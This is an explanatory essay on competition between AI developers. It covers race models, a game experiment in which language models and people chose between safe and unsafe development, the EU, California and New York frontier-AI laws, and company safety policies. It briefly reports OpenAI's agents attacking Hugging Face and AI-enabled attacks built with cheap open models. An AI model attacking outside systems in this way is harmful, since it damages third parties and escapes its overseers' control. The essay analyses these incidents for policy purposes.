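The top row is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50%. Gan then set *κ* at the value that would make three racing developers choose 50%. The 8.3% therefore follows from the assumed race and doesn't measure how any real company weighs risk. The model adds the comparison with the other rows.

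Under the common rule in the third row, capability research gets 0.06% of compute and almost stops. Developers reach the end only because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which would multiply it nearly 3,000 times over 69 months. The 12-month limit is closer to something a legislature might pass, and it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

The prize seems to matter more than the lack of reward for protecting rivals, but how much more depends on which is removed first. If speed stopped affecting the prize, the probability would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's result. When Gan instead kept the prize but made each developer take full account of the hazard from its own research, the probability fell to 33%. By this order, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. Neither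 motive produces much racing alone, because a developer that ignores most of the danger also has less reason to hold back from chasing the prize.

In Gan's baseline, which divides a fixed total hazard among the developers, adding developers makes the race faster. If each new developer instead adds hazard of its own, each may do less research as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

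### Restraint, safety spending and open research

A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. In Gan's baseline, if one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. If the company cuts only to 10%, the probability falls to 68%.

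When one developer slows down, its rivals slow down a little too if the prize is large compared with the value that every developer keeps, but they speed up if it is small. So a company that expects others to follow its example is assuming that the prize in its market is relatively large.

Devoting more compute to safety research lowers the risk, but developers offset some of the gain by racing faster. When Gan raised every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 53.6%. It would have fallen further if the developers hadn't responded by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, the most they could then use. Under a common rule, the same increase in safety research brought the probability down to 4.1%. When Gan instead made safety research more productive, faster racing offset between 26% and 34% of the improvement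 in most of the cases tested.

The most surprising result is that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced. None could get ahead, so they would not race for the prize. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, so each developer would bear the full hazard that its own work added.

This finding applies to an ideal case and is not an argument for releasing powerful models. Gan uses openness to mean publishing research findings, not model weights. The catastrophe in Gan's model comes from misalignment, so the analysis doesn't cover criminals misusing a published AI model. Gan also points out that real companies publish late and keep some work private, both of which bring back a reason to race, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

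Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so each still gains as much as before from speeding up. In the model, the audits wouldn't slow the race, but they could reduce risk by improving safety work, within the limits just described.

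### A lower risk of catastrophe

Many people will find a 75% probability of catastrophe far too high, and Gan repeats the calculation with 25%. A racing developer then accepts a month's delay only if it removes at least 1.7% of the hazard, which is about seven times the common rule's threshold instead of 33 times. The common rule still removes most of the danger, lowering the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%. But the prize now explains less of the gap, 44% on average, and the developers' disregard for one another's losses explains more.

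When the hazard is below about 12%, delay reduces it so little that impatience and disregard for rivals would push developers beyond 50% even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of only 5% to 10%, though not for the fast takeoff the model assumes. If the researchers are right, the race for leadership may be a smaller part of the problem than the main result suggests.

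The value of delay also depends on developers learning from safety research in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only mean more months of living with dangerous models, and in Gan's calculation even a common rule would not slow them down.

### The losses that the companies don't count

Gan's common rule is the one that would maximize the developers' combined profits. The calculation leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefit customers get from better AI. It therefore compares a company's private incentive with the industry's, but not with society's interest.

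A developer's own loss can be much smaller than the total loss. Suppose that three developers are worth $2 trillion each, and that a catastrophe would wipe them out and cost the rest of the world $94 trillion. Each developer would bear 2% of the $100 trillion total. A rule that made all three act as one company would raise that share to 6%, but the company's decision would still leave out the other 94%.

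For a smaller harm, the share can be much higher. If a faulty model causes $500 million of damage, and its developer loses $50 million in sales and expects to pay $100 million in damages, the developer bears 30%. The share is likely to fall as harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it owns. That is a reason to calculate it separately for each kind of harm instead of looking for one figure for the whole industry. The calculation adds up the sales the developer would actually lose and the fines and damages it would actually pay, then divides by the total harm.

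These figures are invented, and the real ones are uncertain. A legislator could still use the method to see which harms the market already discourages fairly well and which it barely discourages.

### When rivals can watch each other

In the models discussed so far, developers choose a speed and stick to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a steady pace, and there is no danger as long as the more capable company stays within what that knowledge can handle. If it goes beyond that limit, it exposes both companies to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The danger stays the same or increases the further it goes.

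Their result depends on how large the danger is compared with the profit from racing. Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible capability progress. The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper one is (1 − *g*)*α*. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, lasting restraint breaks down and the companies race. Above the upper cutoff, racing whatever the rival does no longer pays, and restraint can hold without any government. (The hazard here is a kind of average over the path of a race that begins at the safe limit.)

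Between the cutoffs, each company races if it expects the other to race and slows down if it expects the other to slow down, so either outcome can sustain itself. In one worked example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. If its rival never slows down, a leading company ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That difference of only about 1.5% is enough to make it race, even though both companies would do better if both slowed down.

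Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can develop a model internally for some time before its rival finds out can build up a lead worth more than continued cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for dangers in the middle range and provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, restraint survives only if the delay before discovery is short enough. Information helps here because a company that learns how its rival is behaving can respond later, returning restraint for restraint. It made things worse in Armstrong and colleagues' analysis because each team chose only once, and could use knowledge of its rival's skill only to decide how many corners to cut.

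Faster safety progress also helps more here than in Gan's model, because it reduces the extra growth a company gets by racing and so makes restraint easier to sustain. But in the version where hazard rises in proportion to the distance, companies can still get stuck in a race even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

### Racing at a loss

Two other models go further, showing conditions under which companies race even though they expect to lose by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. When there are more companies, more resources go to speed. Above a certain number of companies, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even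 for the company that gets there, but the companies race anyway.

In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda says companies race "because other firms are racing." A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Dziuda and her coauthors are more optimistic than Gan about one company's restraint, and expect competitors to slow down too if a company can convincingly commit to going slower. They also warn that less computing power doesn't always mean more safety, because when there are few companies, extra resources can let each one do more safety work.

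Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, isolates the logic in a race between two players. Suppose an AI system would be worth $100 billion if it is safe, costs $10 billion to deploy, and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that costs each player $300 billion. A player who deploys first can expect

0.5 × $100 billion − 0.5 × $300 billion − $10 billion = −$110 billion

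A player that lets its rival deploy first gets no prize but still faces the disaster, so its expected payoff is −$150 billion. Going first is $40 billion better, though both players would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling the cost of the disaster to $600 billion lowers the expected payoffs to −$260 billion for going first and −$300 billion for letting the rival go first. Going first is still $40 billion better because the expected loss from the disaster is the same either way.

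With the original numbers, a player would deploy first once a safe system was worth more than $20 billion, but deploying wouldn't be worthwhile in itself until the system was worth $320 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", and it is wider when the potential disaster is worse.

A player who believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, going first reduces its expected loss from disaster by a further $30 billion. In this case, a larger disaster increases the incentive to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each of whom has presented his own company as a safer developer than its rivals.

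The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. A player choosing between deploying now and waiting together with its rival would have good reason to care how bad the disaster would be. Tan acknowledges that a two-player model from RAND, an American policy research institute, allows stable restraint if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain. The RAND researchers nevertheless expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that a greater danger makes restraint easier. So warnings about catastrophe may have little effect once everyone is sure that somebody will deploy, but considerably more while that is in doubt.

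### Races in the laboratory

All these models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026) had people play such a race. In each round, two players simultaneously choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moves a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. It also earns more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chooses safe development and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other chooses unsafe development.

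The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Whoever is ahead when it ends wins 100 points but may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, if the winner always chose unsafe development, and half that if the winner chose it half the time. The loser keeps the points from each round and faces no setback.

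*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from the 341 participants in this experiment. They chose unsafe development 56% of the time over the first five rounds. A standard model of how strategies spread through a population predicts that unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% when the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, but participants' choices showed no clear difference between those two risk levels.

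The other player's choices mattered more. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Winners chose it 16 percentage points more often than losers. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, so a new experiment needs to confirm them, but they fit the idea that racing is self-reinforcing.

Pham and colleagues then had language models play the game. The table shows how often each chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

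| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Each model played 60 times. Most models varied little in their behaviour, while people varied widely. Contrary to most of the predictions above, adding competitors did not consistently increase unsafe play in races with three to five players.

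The models' choices are weak evidence about how companies would behave. Pham and colleagues tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters and told the story differently, its rate of unsafe play changed by as much as 34 percentage points, though the rules were the same. They didn't run that full check on the seven models in the table.

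The human results are more useful, and can show how competition tempts people to take risks. But players in this game risk only their own points, so the experiment can't show how people behave when the harm falls on others. Executives who decide over months, alongside colleagues and lawyers, may also behave differently from volunteers.

### Would developers race if they knew the danger?

Some critics deny that an externality explains the problem. They argue that if AI might kill everyone, it might kill its developers too, so a rational developer who knew this would have no reason to race. In their view, the problem is ignorance, because nobody can foresee what widely used AI will do over decades. A legislature can correct an externality with a charge or a limit, but reducing ignorance takes research, testing and better forecasts.

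The objection is right that developers bear some of the risk, but that doesn't make them as careful as they would be if they bore all of it. A driver who speeds through a village could die in a crash, but he still puts the villagers in more danger than he would if he had to value their lives as much as his own. In the earlier example of a $100 trillion catastrophe, each developer lost everything it owned but bore only 2% of the harm.

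The race models also show that developers can race even when they know the risk, although they would have to care about winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster gives every team the worst possible result, and all the teams know how their precautions affect the odds. They still cut precautions because they also want to avoid losing. In Gan's model, developers know the hazard exactly.

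Ignorance can still make a race worse. Under Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs, two companies that believe the danger is slight will race, even if the true danger is great enough that both would hold back if they knew. Better evidence could then slow them without any new law. Competition also helps keep them ignorant, since a company in a hurry has less time to test, and what it learns about safety may help its rivals as much as itself. A legislature therefore has good reason to both fund research and correct incentives.

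One way to test whether ignorance is the main fault is to look at what happens when someone inside a company points out a danger. If it is, the warning should change the plan.

### A warning inside OpenAI

The New York Times reported such a case in September 2026, in a story that Business Standard carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). According to the story, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

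The Times reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than recollection alone. Employees and outside security researchers also told the reporters that it was part of a pattern. The researchers had found flaws that let them read OpenAI staff's internal communications, and said the company at first disregarded their reports.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly on flaws that outsiders report. He also said OpenAI needed to improve its security work faster and had already slowed some of its AI development. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, reports his comments and quotes Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security. Saxe thought OpenAI's security was about what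 one would expect from a company that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its competitors than about strengthening its own systems.

The emails show that a release schedule took priority over a warning. They don't show that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, or that pressure from rivals set the schedule, though the latter is a reasonable guess in this industry. OpenAI mainly blames a prototype it never planned to sell, so a rush to release that model can't explain the attack. Inadequate monitoring during tests could explain it, whether or not the model was meant for sale.

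OpenAI also acted against its own commercial interest in late September, when it scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). A company in a race can evidently stop. But OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face attack had drawn worldwide attention, when another failure would have hurt it far more than a few months earlier. When the earlier warning came, the danger was not yet public, and OpenAI kept to its schedule.

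## Deciding which developers and models carry the heavier duties

If competition leads developers to take less care than the danger warrants, a legislature can require more. But it can hardly require the same care from a student adapting a model on a laptop as from a company training one on 100,000 chips. So it needs a trigger, a fact about a model or its developer that brings the heavier duties into force.

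A trigger should pick out the dangerous cases and be practical to apply as law. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires state officials to review its thresholds every year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an unofficial copy of the enacted text, officials must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

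### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. A developer with 100,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and at $2 per chip per hour it would spend about $140 million. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> would cost a tenth as much. A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against the bills for chips and electricity.

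Compute is an imperfect measure because it reflects what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives an example. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI released o1, which performed better because it used more compute while answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

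A developer can also stay under the threshold by choosing which compute to count. Many developers train models on text written by other models, so rules have to specify whether the compute used to produce that text counts, and whether failed training runs count. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) in the total. But a developer can still train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for far less compute.

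A compute threshold therefore misses some dangerous models. It also covers more harmless ones each year, because chips get cheaper and ordinary models cross the threshold. California's legislators tried to limit the second problem in SB 1047 by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.

### Tested capability

A capability trigger applies when a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. This trigger is the one most closely tied to the harm, and many developers use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. It seldom applies to harmless models, but it misses any danger that nobody thought to test for.

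Using test results to assign legal duties is awkward because nobody knows the result until the model exists, which is too late for duties that should apply during training. Booz Allen found that the result also depends on which version the testers use, so a developer could escape the duties by submitting one that scores lower.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability trigger would also reward developers for not investigating dangers, since a company that found one would take on new duties. This would be especially damaging now, when the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models.

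In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes compulsory testing by a qualified third party for every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could speed up the other three risks. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. A developer above the threshold couldn't avoid scrutiny by choosing not to look for dangerous capabilities, though a capable model below it would still go untested.

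### Number of users

Counting users measures exposure, which is roughly the number of tasks in the earlier calculation of expected harm. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses this measure for online platforms and puts extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A threshold based on the number of users suits harms that spread because a system is widely used. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an attack on an AI system with hundreds of millions of users could make many other systems fail, even if the model itself had no catastrophic abilities.

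A threshold based on the number of users works badly for rare and severe harms. A homework helper with 100 million users would trigger the duties, but a model that a company uses only internally would not, because it has no customers to count. The prototype behind much of the Hugging Face attack would have escaped the duties. A developer can also sell through other companies' apps and say that the users belong to those companies, and nobody can count the people running copies of an open-weight model.

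### Size and spending

A company's revenue or spending shows how much regulation it can afford. It also roughly indicates whether the company is near the frontier, because frontier models are expensive. Inspectors can check the figure against the company's accounts. A company might split into subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but a legislature can prevent this by combining the figures for all companies under common control, as California does.

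Revenue and spending thresholds can cover different developers. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell has no revenue, but a spending threshold would cover it. Either measure misses a small company with a dangerous model, and either one used alone can cover a large company whose models are ordinary.

### The laws in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of business users.

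Developers in this tier, including those that publish their models' weights, must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine until 2 August 2026 and gave developers until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but did not propose changing the dates for the systemic-risk tier.

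California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law has two tiers. The first covers any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. When the company releases the model, it must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in one incident.

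The heavier tier covers developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a frontier safety policy and follow it. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

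New York's RAISE Act started out tougher. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that adopted California's two tiers. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

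The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is still stricter than California's law in places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and share the cost of running it, and the office can add reporting duties by regulation.

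| | EU systemic-risk tier | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
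| Duties begin | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

European and Californian penalties differ far more than the duties they enforce. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could face a European fine of up to $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which that developer takes in about every 26 minutes. Fines for several violations can add up, and the company would dislike the publicity, but a $1 million fine does little to offset what it can gain by releasing a model a month early.

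Smaller frontier developers don't face even those fines. They have duties in both California and New York, but only large developers can be penalized for breaking them.

### Three companies, six thresholds

These three invented companies each have a model that can break into a well-defended network without help:

- The large developer used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train its model. It has revenue of $20 billion, spends $15 billion a year on AI and has 300 million users.
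- The small developer used 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It has revenue of $40 million, spends $200 million a year on AI and has 500,000 users.
- The fine-tuner downloaded an open-weight model that had taken another company 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and spent 10<sup>23</sup> more on making it better at hacking. It has revenue of $10 million, spends $5 million a year on AI and has 2,000 users.

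| Trigger | Large developer | Small developer | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations (EU) | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations (California and New York, lighter duties) | Caught | Missed | Probably missed |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million revenue (California and New York, heavier duties) | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Dangerous capability | Caught | Caught, if somebody tests it | Caught, if somebody tests it |
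| 45 million monthly users | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| $1 billion a year spent on AI | Caught | Missed | Missed |

The large developer meets every trigger, so the choice of trigger matters mainly for the other two developers. If the small developer had used 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, California's lighter duties would have required it to report incidents, but not to publish a safety policy or risk assessment.

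The fine-tuner is the hardest case. Under SB 53, its model counts as a frontier model because the compute total includes the original training. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used that much compute, and the fine-tuner has used only a tiny fraction. The wording leaves some room for argument about whether the fine-tuner qualifies. In Europe, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally make a company responsible for a modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute, and the fine-tuner used 0.05%.

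The company that trained the original model may still have duties, but it can't control what the fine-tuner does.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators should regulate the companies that build AI models instead of looking for the right property of models to trigger regulation. In their sample wording, the law would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

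Those who favor regulating AI developers as institutions compare AI with finance. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a maker's later actions rarely make a drug it has already shipped more dangerous. They supervise banks as institutions because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers are more like banks in this respect, since their models change quickly and need continuous monitoring to stay safe. The list of companies at the frontier also changes more slowly than the list of their models.

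Some dangers can't be traced to any one model. A company might let a rival government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. The Hugging Face attack, which happened a year after the paper came out, fits this argument well, because its causes went beyond any one model and a duty on OpenAI as a company could cover all of them.

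Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, and SB 53 requires a new report only when a model is new or "substantially modified". The law leaves large developers to describe in their own policies how they decide whether a change is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each company disclose at regular intervals any dangerous abilities it has found in its systems, and report major decisions in between.

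They are equally doubtful about putting the main duties on the people who use AI. In their reading, a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, could have required an employer to write a risk plan and an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media.

They argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat a company as a single entity if it splits itself up to stay below the threshold. An attempt would also be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

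Their proposal deals less well with small developers and fine-tuners. They accept that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and on how to regulate those models they write that "we do not have any very good answer". This was a worry about the future when they published the paper in July 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 the NCSC was reporting attacks with cheap open models.

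Spending is also a proxy, and it can go out of date as compute did. If training becomes cheaper, a company might build a dangerous model for a fifth of the threshold. Even when the rules apply to the whole company, somebody still has to decide which of its models need the strongest safeguards.

In practice, the two approaches overlap. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a mixed law as a sensible intermediate step. Under such a law, a model brings its developer under the law, but the duties cover the whole company. California and New York have partly done this. Their compute threshold identifies the developer, and a large developer must then write a policy covering security, internal governance and its own use of its models.

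The company is the better target for continuing duties such as security, monitoring and disclosure. But a law that relies on company size alone will miss the cases that the autumn's attacks made more pressing, so it also needs to cover any developer, however small, whose model clearly has one of a short list of dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a rule might be reasonable if legislators draft it cautiously. The regulator should be able to order a test itself, so that developers have less to gain from not checking for these abilities.

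### Protecting incumbents or moving the risk

Heavier duties might protect the companies that bear them from smaller competitors. If audits and tests cost $5 million a year, they would take 0.03% of the large developer's AI spending and 2.5% of the small developer's, while a start-up spending $20 million would use a quarter of its budget on them. Outsiders have another reason to be suspicious because the leading companies have published their own blueprints for federal law.

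These figures support a higher tier of duties for the largest companies rather than the same duties for everyone. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, writes that the blueprint's audits and evaluations before release would work as a "tollbooth" for a start-up growing into that tier. OpenAI says a federal framework shouldn't lock today's industry structure into law, but Khan objects that the blueprint doesn't say where the threshold would be or who would pay.

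Under the present state laws, the cost is modest. A company must have $500 million in revenue to reach the heavier tier, so a $5 million bill would take 1% of its revenue at that threshold. Compulsory testing before release could hurt more, because a start-up with one product and six months' cash can't wait for a test as easily as a company with ten products. A regulator could reduce the larger company's advantage by setting deadlines for its tests and basing fees on revenue.

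More tiers would also make the increase in duties from one tier to the next smaller. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. All companies above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would publish reports on their models. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety policy and an annual audit. Continuous outside assessment would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

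The bill has two gaps. A laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $10 billion. The summary also describes a power for officials to raise the thresholds but none to lower them, so they could exempt companies as the industry grows but couldn't extend the heavier duties to cheaper models that gain dangerous abilities.

The other worry is that heavier duties on leading developers will shift risk to developers under less scrutiny. Customers who dislike a leading company's restrictions can switch to a model with fewer. If the leaders slow down, smaller rivals may also have more to gain from catching up, though in Gan's model the rivals don't always speed up.

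The state laws mostly require disclosure, which is unlikely to drive much business away. Rules that could block a release would create a stronger incentive to move. Even then, work that moves to a weaker developer usually moves to a weaker model, which can do less harm until it catches up. A legislature could use that time to extend the duties. California's legislators anticipated this need and wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

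### Whether federal law will override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, a rule called pre-emption. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the state frontier AI laws. SB 53 was in force, and the RAISE Act was due to take effect on schedule.

The Trump administration has also tried other ways to limit state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comments on a proposed statement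 that federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state law.

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but in May the state replaced it with a weaker law before any judge had ruled. The timing suggests that a lawsuit can lead a state to change its law even if the plaintiffs don't win in court, although Colorado may have had other reasons too.

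Congress could settle this by statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, targeted the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting.

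On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would leave more protective state laws in place. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. It is less clear who would decide which law is more protective when, for example, a state requires faster but less detailed reports.

Either version would keep state laws that apply to businesses generally. California sued OpenAI under state law in November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit includes a nuisance claim (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Nuisance law doesn't depend on how much compute a company used, so that claim would probably survive.

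The timing of pre-emption may matter as much as its scope. Writing about OpenAI's blueprint, Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws before the federal system is ready to replace them. The FRONTIER Act carries a similar danger because it would give officials 180 days to write some of its most important rules. Congress could avoid a gap by overriding each state duty only once its federal replacement is in effect.

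The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

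## Writing a company safety policy that holds under competition

A frontier safety policy states which safeguards a developer will apply at which levels of capability. The California and New York laws leave most of its contents to the developer. Companies tend to write a policy before they have a dangerous model, when caution requires little sacrifice. The policy has to constrain the company later, when a rival is about to release a model and the company's own safeguards are behind schedule.

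Most policies use roughly the same procedure:

1. The developer names a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model much more dangerous.
2. It tests each new model to see whether the model has that ability or is close to it.
3. If so, it applies safeguards that it described in advance.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, it holds the model back until they are.

Holding a model back usually costs far more than testing it, so competition is most likely to break the policy there.

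### Following one threshold: biological weapons

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force in early December 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

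Testing for this is hard. In a post explaining an earlier version, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But a model that answers questions correctly may still not help a novice much in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a trial in a real laboratory to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

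Anthropic treats an uncertain result as a reason to apply the safeguards anyway. It first activated them in May 2025, under the name ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The update log that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its policy describes the planned design in four layers:

- access controls, which let vetted users do legitimate work that the safeguards would otherwise block;
- classifiers, AI models that read requests and answers as they happen and block dangerous ones;
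- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model;
- a rapid response to each new jailbreak.

ASL-3 also includes security measures against theft of the model's weights.

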